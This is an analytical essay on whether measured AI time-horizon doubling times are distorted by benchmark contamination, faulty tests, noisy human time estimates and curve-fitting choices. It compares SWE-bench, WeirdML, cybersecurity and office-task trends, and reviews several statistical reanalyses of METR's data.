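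The original SWE-bench paper's check for contamination can't be used on recent models, because every issue in the benchmark dates from before their training data ends. The check compared issues by when developers had resolved them, since models relying on memory should do better on issues from before their training ended. The paper found no difference in difficulty, but it tested models from 2023, which could solve few issues of any age. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites this finding to argue that contamination matters little.

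### Faulty tests and changes in setup

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because many tests reject correct solutions. It audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't mention, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't ask for.

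Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else and had no memory of the solutions would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9% when OpenAI wrote. Near that ceiling, faulty tests make recent growth look slower than it is. Memorisation has the opposite effect because it helps models pass those same tests.

The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed. Its September 2026 account, *SWE-bench Verified*, repeats that estimate but labels the whole benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes each project's version history after the issue so that models can't look up the developers' fix during the test. Models could still remember the fix from training.

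Epoch AI also upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, which raised scores significantly. It retested the key models and now shows only the new results by default. A trend that combined old scores for early models with new scores for later ones would overstate growth.

### Fresh and private tasks

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live continually add new issues from public projects to avoid testing models on solutions they may have seen in training. Researchers can then limit a test to issues that appeared after a model's release. Chen and colleagues did this with 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of them, compared with 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

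This gap corresponds, by the same conversion as before, to a horizon about 5 times shorter on the fresh tasks. Familiarity with the code can explain only part of the gap, because disguising SWE-bench Verified shortened the same model's horizon by a factor of just 1.7. The fresh tasks may also be harder, or their tests may have more faults.

Chen and colleagues also disguised the fresh tasks, and the score stayed at 17.3%. They conclude that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder. But the sample is small. The model solved 19 tasks in each condition, so a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The number of steps the model took is better evidence. With the disguise, it rose by 8% on the fresh tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified, as we would expect if the model knew the older code much better.

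SWE-bench Pro limits contamination partly by keeping some of its tasks private. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026) reports that it has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, some of them private. Only 731 of the tasks are public. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, after the company's contamination test found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro and no model reproduced a complete fix. The public part still has some contamination. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens its results on both benchmarks for signs of memorisation and excludes the problems it flags.

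The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and stopped recommending it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers put the share at 34.1%. For 9.4% of the tasks, the most common complaint was that weak tests let incomplete solutions pass.

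That leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that should mostly cause correct solutions to fail. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the faulty tasks, either because it guessed what the hidden tests required or because it had seen the solutions.

A newer benchmark, DeepSWE, takes all its problems from private code. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as 113 problems in five programming languages, all checked by human experts. The problems are harder to diagnose than those in SWE-bench and need more code, so a lower score on DeepSWE would not by itself be evidence of contamination on SWE-bench.

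### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers may reject a change that passes every test. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by five models, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them, even though the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

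After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 points lower than scores based on the tests, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on what models can do.

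METR also calculated time horizons under both standards, using the annotators' time estimates.

| Model | Horizon, tests | Horizon, maintainers | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 4 min | 2 min | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 2.6 |

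Lines fitted to these rounded figures give a doubling time of about 4 months when tests judge the solutions and 14 months when maintainers do. A real difference of that size would be larger than any other correction considered so far, but METR's 95% interval ranges from a doubling time 2 months shorter under the maintainers' decisions to one 158 months longer. The maintainers' horizons are mostly at or below the length of the shortest tasks, where the fit has little data, and the first model strongly affects both slopes.

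The scores themselves give only slightly clearer evidence. They rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for one of the three projects it had the opposite sign. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about the same data, questions whether the acceptance rates show steady improvement. METR's only firm conclusion is that the tests overstate the level of performance by a large factor.

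The same data also weaken the case for a 70-day doubling time. Measured by the tests, horizons doubled about every 130 days from June 2024 to September 2025, nearly the same as the 131 days on TH1.1 since 2023. The setups differ, and METR used only 95 of the 500 tasks. Still, we would expect a slowdown as models approach the benchmark's ceiling and move past the short tasks whose times the annotators underestimated most.

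### What a cleaned benchmark would need

Nobody appears to have published a doubling time for SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live, SWE-bench Pro or DeepSWE. To estimate one, researchers need to know how long the tasks take people and how models released over several years perform on them. METR can estimate a horizon from a single overall score if it knows the spread of human times, but it must assume how steeply success falls with task length. Results for individual tasks are better because they let researchers check whether longer tasks are harder for models. The price of a task is a poor substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to how much a job paid.

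The rise in SWE-bench Pro scores from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months allows a very rough estimate of the horizon's doubling time. The odds of success grew by a factor of 13. If each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by 1.8, the horizon doubled 4.3 times, or once every 56 days. If success on these tasks depended twice as strongly on their length, the doubling time would be twice as long, at 3.7 months. Neither figure is a measurement, and better scaffolds or later leaks may have caused part of the rise. But the rise shows that scores can climb very quickly on a benchmark where OpenAI had found little memorisation.

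Comparing one model's scores on two benchmarks doesn't separate contamination from differences in difficulty, and it can't show whether the error has grown. To find out whether it has, researchers would need to make the same comparison for older and newer models, but Chen and colleagues tested only recent ones.

Researchers could measure a cleaner trend by running every model since GPT-4 on fresh issues with the same scaffold and timing people on the same tasks. None of the models could have memorised the solutions, because the issues would be newer than the models. Developers have withdrawn some early models, so researchers may have to start the trend with a later model.

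Until then, the disguised tasks allow a rough estimate of the possible error. Suppose familiar code doubled the measured horizon of a model released in early 2026 and did nothing for GPT-4 three years earlier. A measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 149 days. The effect on METR's own trend should be smaller, since only about 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 have public solutions, although those include some of the longest tasks.

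## Trends on tasks built to be novel and in other domains

Leaked solutions to METR's tasks cannot affect a trend measured on entirely different problems. Several groups have measured time horizons on such problems, including unusual machine-learning exercises, hacking challenges and office work. Most of their doubling times since 2023 or 2024 are between four and six months, close to METR's.

### WeirdML

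WeirdML is a set of 17 machine-learning tasks designed to be unusual. In one task, each sample is a set of 512 points on a plane. Some points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns from 1,000 labelled samples to identify the shape in new ones. The program must finish within two minutes on a single graphics card.

Nobody has timed people on these tasks, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* asked four AI models to estimate how long a median AI researcher, working without AI help, would need to score 25, 50, 70, 90 and 95% on each task. The models saw the task description, the rules for the imagined researcher, and AI-written programs with their scores. The models' estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold.

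Each run then counts as a pass or a failure at each of the five scores, and the author fits a logistic curve like METR's to the results. The 50% horizon rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A line through the ten models that each set a new record gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8. That interval includes METR's figure for models since 2023, 131 days (4.3 months), but not its long-run figure of 196 days (6.4 months).

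WeirdML therefore seems to confirm the faster rate, but this depends on the estimated human times. The author's own estimates for three of the tasks, made before looking at the models' estimates, were lower by a factor of 3 for a score of 25% and a factor of 8 for a score of 95%. The author is fairly sure that the models overestimate the time needed for the highest scores, because a person with weeks to spend could, for example, label data by hand or work out how it was generated.

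Scaling all the human-time estimates to match the author's lowers the horizons by a factor of 3 to 8 and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, with an interval from 4.4 to 6.8. This interval includes METR's long-run figure and narrowly excludes the recent one, so the correction changes which of the two rates WeirdML supports. The correction is based on one person's guesses about three tasks. It lengthens the doubling time because it shortens the human times most for high scores, which newer models reach more often.

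The author also found a reason to doubt the correction. If human time measured difficulty perfectly, GPT-5 would have the same horizon whether it was calculated from low scores or high ones. Its horizon is shorter for high scores, and the correction widens the gap. The author suspects that part of the gap is real. Writing a lot of routine code to reach 50% on one task might take a person as long as finding the clever idea that gives 95% on another, but AI has a much bigger advantage at writing routine code.

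WeirdML's horizons are also much longer than METR's. Opus 4.6's horizon on WeirdML is about three times its 12 hours on METR's TH1.1, and GPT-4's is about seven times its METR horizon. Overestimated human times probably explain much of the gap. WeirdML's imagined researcher is also a median one with no AI help, while METR times experienced professionals and let those working on RE-Bench use language models. After the correction, the horizons are close to METR's, which the author thinks is probably a coincidence.

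Unusual tasks protect against memorisation because nobody has published solutions to them, but they don't protect against training on similar work. WeirdML's tasks call for standard tools such as PyTorch, a machine-learning library, so a developer that trains its models on many small machine-learning problems will probably raise their scores on both WeirdML and METR's suite.

WeirdML helps explain a jump in METR's data. On TH1.1, Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. On WeirdML, Opus 4.6's horizon was only 23% longer than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, compared with the roughly 33% expected from the trend. The lack of a similar jump on WeirdML fits METR's suspicion that a few RE-Bench tasks had a large effect on its estimate.

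### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from published scores. It fitted a success curve where it had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels. When it had only an overall score, it used the slope of the curve from its own tasks. It also corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing.

AI models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, and these horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months. Growth rates varied widely between domains. Horizons doubled about every 3 months on Mock AIME, a set of contest problems for strong high-school students, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

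The 40- to 100-fold gap between visual computer use and software amounts to about two years of growth. Poor tools may explain part of it. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor tools are a weaker explanation for WebArena, where horizons were still short even though models can read a web page's structure.

Video benchmarks gave no usable horizon because a video's length barely predicted whether a model could answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, measuring only the length of the parts of each video that mattered for the answer, and again found little or no relationship. A person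 can skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long they need to answer. Timed human attempts might have predicted success better, but METR could not find any.

METR excludes a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. Below that level, METR considers the link between length and success too weak for a horizon to mean much.

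Even on the benchmarks that passed, the human times were often rough estimates. For Mock AIME, METR started from the exam's 15 questions and 180 minutes and assumed the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, it used the lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for how often people succeed. METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths, and it also found errors from the approximate method. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, the method overstated growth because success falls more steeply with task length than METR assumes by default.

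The choice of benchmarks may also favour fast growth. Researchers build benchmarks that are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for, and they may prefer subjects where they expect progress soon. Self-driving was the only domain that METR measured without a benchmark, and its time horizon grew the slowest, at 0.6 doublings a year. But self-driving also involves a different kind of AI system, so its slower growth doesn't show how much of the growth in other domains is due to the choice of benchmarks.

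### Cybersecurity

Hacking challenges are a useful comparison because success is easy to check, but many of them are public. Irregular, a security company, warns in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that models absorb public challenges in training, which can distort results on sets such as Cybench. It also tests models on private challenges that its experts design to avoid overlap with public ones.

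*Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) gives an early estimate based on five benchmarks, with a doubling time of about 5 months and a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Many of the human times were estimates based on Cybench, which records how quickly the first team in a competition solved each challenge. In comments on the original study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that the use of first-team times could be an important reason why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's. If the fastest team always needs the same fraction of a typical expert's time, this shortens every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time.

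Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it measured a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Growth in METR's data was also faster since 2024 than over the whole period. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours when limited to two million tokens per task.

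The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of 96 cyber tasks, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. Only 8 of the 70 call for more than ten years' experience. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Irregular and another security company helped build the advanced tasks. AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which also makes it harder for solutions to leak, but it has not said that every task in the suite is private.

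AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave a doubling time of about eight months, based on models since 2023 and experts' estimates of how long the tasks take people. In February 2026, AISI put it at 4.7 months. The newer figure covers only models since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which may account for part of the change. It also uses 80% horizons, although AISI's earlier estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%.

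AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 4.7-month doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when single models were left out. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its tasks, but it has few timed attempts at the six that take eight hours or more.

AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable. Newer models gain more from larger budgets, so the limit probably makes growth look slower than it is. Even with the limit, the suite became too easy within months. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether this was a faster trend or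 a single jump.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and places Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 at 2 to 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview's jump on AISI's six long tasks is therefore unlikely to be only a quirk of those tasks.

AISI has since built harder tests in which a model must break into a simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so there was no official solution to leak. The two models named in the title broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. One network is not enough to estimate a doubling time, but the result is good evidence that rapid progress in hacking continued through 2026 without help from remembered answers.

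### Office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens to the doubling time when the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether models succeed at it. The study uses 6,648 tasks from many occupations, taken from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. In the study, 41 models answered concrete examples of these tasks, and workers with relevant experience rated more than 60,000 of the written answers. An answer counts as a success if the worker thinks a manager would accept it without edits. Human ratings avoid the errors of automatic scoring programs, but raters' opinions differ.

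Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. Task length had no statistically significant effect in half of the 22 occupation groups. In METR's 2025 data, Mertens and colleagues found a drop four times as large, 1.08, for the same increase in length.

The doubling time was nevertheless only 2.7 months. To see why, write the log-odds of success as

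α + δR − b log₁₀ T

where T is human time, R is the model's release date in years, δ is the yearly improvement and b is how steeply success falls with length. At a fixed success rate, log₁₀ T grows by δ/b a year, so the doubling time in years is

(b log₁₀ 2)/δ

With b = 0.27, a doubling time of 2.7 months implies a yearly improvement, δ, of about 0.36. That raises a success rate from 60% to 70% in 15 months, which matches what Mertens and colleagues observed on tasks of about an hour and a half. If b were 1.08, the same δ would give a doubling time of 10.8 months.

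The 2.7-month doubling time therefore results mostly from the flat curve. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to measure progress by success rates. By that measure, failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. METR's rule would exclude the data, because doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only about 8%.

Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to reconcile it with METR's, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data also hardly changes its slope. They think the curves more likely differ because METR's tasks have definite answers, while office work often allows many acceptable ones.

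The format of the tasks may also matter. Each example had to contain all the information needed, and the models had to reply in no more than 700 words, without opening files or using software. Even for computer and mathematical occupations, the drop was only 0.29, so the subject of the tasks alone doesn't explain the difference from METR's data.

### What the task sets have in common

If true horizons in all these areas had kept doubling every 196 days, METR's long-run figure for software, each faster measured trend would have to come from a growing bias. The table shows how large that bias would have to be. It omits the office tasks because their doubling time is so uninformative.

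| Task set | Measured doubling time | Bias needed (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1.1, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 0.92 |
| WeirdML, AI estimates of human time | 4.8 months | 0.64 |
| WeirdML, scaled to its author's estimates | 5.7 months | 0.24 |
| AISI's cyber tasks, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 0.69 |
| Lyptus's cyber tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 0.24 |

Leaked solutions are unlikely to have caused all these biases. The sets probably share few tasks, if any, so for leaks to cause them, developers would have had to pick up more solutions to each set with every new generation of models. Agreement between the sets is therefore stronger evidence against leaks than any check on METR's tasks alone.

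Estimated human times could more easily affect several task sets at once. On WeirdML, scaling to the author's estimates removes more than half of the bias needed. METR and AISI also rely mostly on estimates for their longest tasks. If people tend to overestimate long tasks by more than short ones, all of these trends are too steep, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

The same is true of what developers choose to train for, since reinforcement learning can improve code, mathematics and hacking at once. Growth on these tasks would then be real but faster than on other work. The longer doubling times do come mainly from measurements that don't depend on automatic scoring. They include about 20 months for self-driving, 14 months when maintainers judged code on SWE-bench Verified, and 10.8 months for office tasks, assuming success fell with task length as steeply as in METR's data.

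Each of these three figures is weak evidence. Self-driving uses different technology, the maintainers' figure has a very wide interval, and the slope of the last one comes from another set of tasks. But they all suggest that the four-to-six-month doubling times may not apply to work that a program can't check.

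## Reanalyses of METR's data with other statistical methods

METR and several outside authors have checked the doubling time for errors by reanalysing METR's tasks and runs with different statistical methods, mostly in 2026. Their corrections change individual models' horizons by a few per cent to more than a factor of two. The doubling time changes much less, because most corrections either shift all models' horizons by similar amounts or affect only the newest models.

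### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen a horizon

METR's note of March 2026, which disclosed the mistaken extra term in its fit, also explains how the term worked. METR's program was supposed to choose the horizon h and steepness β that made a model's observed successes and failures most likely. Instead it maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The second part favors a small β, which means a flat curve. As the curve flattens, it pivots around the middle of the data, so the term shifted strong and weak models' 50% horizons in opposite directions. The term also lowered 80% horizons, most for earlier models, so these horizons also appeared to grow too fast.

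Alexander Barry, who wrote the note for METR, then looked for other modelling choices that might matter as much. One problem is that the logistic curve's predicted success rate quickly approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but strong models occasionally fail even very short tasks that should be trivial for them. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on 100 attempts at such tasks, and the model fails 10 of them. The fit's error, which is the sum of −log(probability) over all outcomes, is then about 69. A curve that predicts 90% has an error of about 33. Minimising this error therefore favours a flatter curve, even if it matches the longer tasks less well.

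The best-fitting logistic curve must also predict the same weighted total of successes as the AI model achieved. If it predicts fewer successes on short tasks than the AI model achieved, it must predict more on longer ones, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Failures on tasks far beyond the horizon would limit this effect, but TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

Barry demonstrated the problem by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The same change did not substantially reduce any other model's 50% horizon. If Opus 4.6 were the newest of eleven models spaced evenly over three years, correcting an error of this size would lengthen a 131-day doubling time to 134 days.

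In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa described a related weakness. Because the logistic curve has only two parameters, its top and bottom can't be fitted separately, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Kwa would prefer a spline, which is a flexible curve built from joined pieces, constrained so that it can only fall as tasks get longer. METR kept the logistic curve partly because it wanted a method that was easy to understand.

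Barry tried about ten alternatives to METR's method. Some capped the success rate on easy tasks at 99.5%, some used curves that approach 100% more slowly, and some averaged nearby results without assuming a particular curve shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the methods, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12.

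A 35% cut equals 0.62 doublings. If an error of that size had built up evenly over the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the corrected doubling time would be 142 days instead of 131. The true effect is probably smaller, because the choice of curve made less difference for most other models.

### Noise in the human times

Barry also found that about 80% of single human baselines fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true time, judging by tasks that several people completed. For METR's estimates of human time, the factor is 4, judging by tasks that METR first estimated and later timed.

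At the top of the suite, these errors make models look more capable than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times are too high. For example, a model that completes a 6-hour task recorded as 24 hours appears capable of day-long work. The same errors lower 80% horizons, because a long task recorded as short adds failures among the short tasks, where the model should almost always succeed.

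One simple check counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and older models' by less. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so they cannot be due only to a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

Barry's other check, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds more noise to the data to estimate what the existing noise has done. It has three steps:

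1. Multiply each human time by a random factor, using the amount of noise measured for baselines or estimates. Repeat this 200 times at each noise level λ, where λ = 1 adds as much noise variance as the data already contain, and compute the horizon each time.
2. Fit the curve H(λ) = H(0)e^(kλ) to the results, where H(0) is the original horizon.
3. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the added noise would exactly cancel the existing noise. The corrected horizon is H(0)e^(−k).

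For Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45. Doubling the noise variance therefore raises the horizon by about 57%, and removing the noise lowers it by about 36%. The table below shows the results for four of the curves. The uncorrected horizons are calculated from Barry's corrected horizons and percentage changes.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
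|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 min | 76 min |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 min | 85 min |
| Logistic with the same β for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 min | 90 min |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 min | 74 min |

The four 50% horizons differ by up to 3.6 hours before the correction and by about 1 hour after it. The corrections for curve shape and noise therefore overlap, and adding them would count much of the same error twice. The curve with a shared β hardly changes, perhaps because noise in the longest tasks can't flatten one model's curve without flattening the others.

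SIMEX relies on extrapolating a trend to a noise level that nobody can observe. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry's rough conclusion is that noise may have inflated METR's standard estimate enough to justify cutting it by 25 to 40%. Even the lowest corrected figure in the table is within the 5.3 to 66 hour interval that Cotra gives for Opus 4.6.

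Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5, so the error affects the slope only through the newest models. If only the newest of eleven evenly spaced models needed its horizon cut by 36%, the correction would lengthen the doubling time from 131 to 136 days.

### Failed attempts and the choice of people

Barry's note doesn't recalculate the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did in November 2026, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans when estimating both the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's estimate is 131 days, so a 10% change would make it 118 or 144 days.

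The horizons of individual models were less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If the error affected all tasks equally, it would shift every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

METR's recorded times leave out people who gave up, and accounting for these failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If the increase were 28% for GPT-4 and 47% for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would fall only from 131 to 128 days.

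This correction partly offsets Barry's correction for noise. If both apply to Opus 4.6 and we can simply multiply them, its horizon would be 6 to 18% lower than METR's estimate, instead of 36% lower.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time more. Suppose the people who did 12-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did tasks of a few minutes. The measured horizons of GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours) are 7.7 doublings apart, but they would be 8.7 apart if the same people had done all the tasks. The true doubling time would then be 116 days instead of 131.

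The bias could also arise without anyone assigning tasks by skill, because only the best people may succeed at the hardest tasks. To measure it, researchers need to know who attempted which task, so they can compare each person's speed with other people's across several tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for these data.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

To estimate how difficulty rises with human time, Nguyen and Fithian analysed the results of all 26 models together. In their first method,

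log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

where t is human time, α is a model's ability and β is the same for all models. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline that can bend but never fall, and all models share it. Barry had fitted a separate spline to each model, which leaves much less data for each curve.

Their second method uses item-response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each task has its own difficulty, which can differ from the average for its length, and tasks from the same family tend to differ in the same direction. The method also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to have the same outcome. In 83% of model-task pairs, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, whereas the simpler logistic fit predicts about 60%. Repeated attempts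 at one task therefore provide less information than METR's fit assumes.

Under both methods, estimated task difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their methods by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Both methods were more accurate than the logistic curve with a shared β on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves are almost the same as the logistic one, so they provide little evidence about whether the latest horizons are too high.

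The paper doesn't dispute the exponential trend or give a new doubling time. But the poorly defined horizons of early models can affect trends that start in 2023. If the oldest of eleven evenly spaced models had a true horizon twice as long as measured, the doubling time would be 139 days instead of 131, and if it were half as long, 124 days. The effect would be larger if several early models had errors in the same direction.

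Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities, α, from their second method and found the two almost identical after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of time horizons in the strict sense. The match also supports the trend, because the abilities, which are not converted back into human time, rise almost as steadily as METR's log horizons.

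Nobody knows the shape of f for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly over some range of longer tasks, horizons in that range will double quickly even if ability grows no faster. TH2 includes much longer tasks than TH1.1, so its doubling time of 3.6 months could reflect this effect.

### Exponential growth or something faster

Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), also used item-response theory but included the growth of ability over time in the same fit. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's two-step method gives almost the same figure, 131 days. Moss treated the human times as exactly known, so the interval is too narrow.

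Moss then tried three other growth curves: a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve, which levels off. These three and the exponential all fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well, but their forecasts differ much more. On average, the quadratic reaches month-long tasks 10 months earlier than the exponential, and 125-year tasks about two and a half years earlier.

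Three years of data can't settle whether growth is accelerating, as an invented example shows. Suppose growth speeds up steadily from 2.3 to 3.3 doublings a year over that period. A straight line fitted to the log horizons, with a slope of 2.8, is never off by more than 0.25 doublings, or 19%. METR's intervals for single models usually extend by a factor of 2 in each direction, so a difference this small is easy to miss. But if growth keeps accelerating at the same rate for three more years, the true horizon will be more than nine times as long as the line predicts.

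In the comments, Kwa pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 and guessed that the earlier models would favour an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss added the earlier data, but the four curves still fitted about equally well. The early models also create a visible bend in the trend that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The power-law fit gave no evidence that growth had already been slowing, but the S-curve fitted about as well as the others, so the data don't rule out a future slowdown.

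Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model can have an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task but a lower average success rate across all one-hour tasks. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. Moss estimated it at 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one.

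Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition, because it fits the curve to results from all tasks, not just typical ones. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes a typical task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar fit and found 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. The statistician suggested that Moss's 80% horizons are too short because the fit treats errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

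The dispute has little effect on the doubling time. Moss finds that the typical-task horizon is about 26 times the random-task horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 22 times for the newest model. Moss describes the gap as a level shift that changes forecasts by no more than about a year.

### Horizons relative to human success rates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) reports a much shorter doubling time, 1.9 months, by defining a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to the human success rate. The post uses this definition because people also succeed less often at longer tasks. METR's baseliners had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes.

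If a model's success rate is σ(a + b log₂ t) and the human rate is σ(a′ + b′ log₂ t), with t in minutes, the two curves cross at

log₂ t = (a′ − a)/(b − b′)

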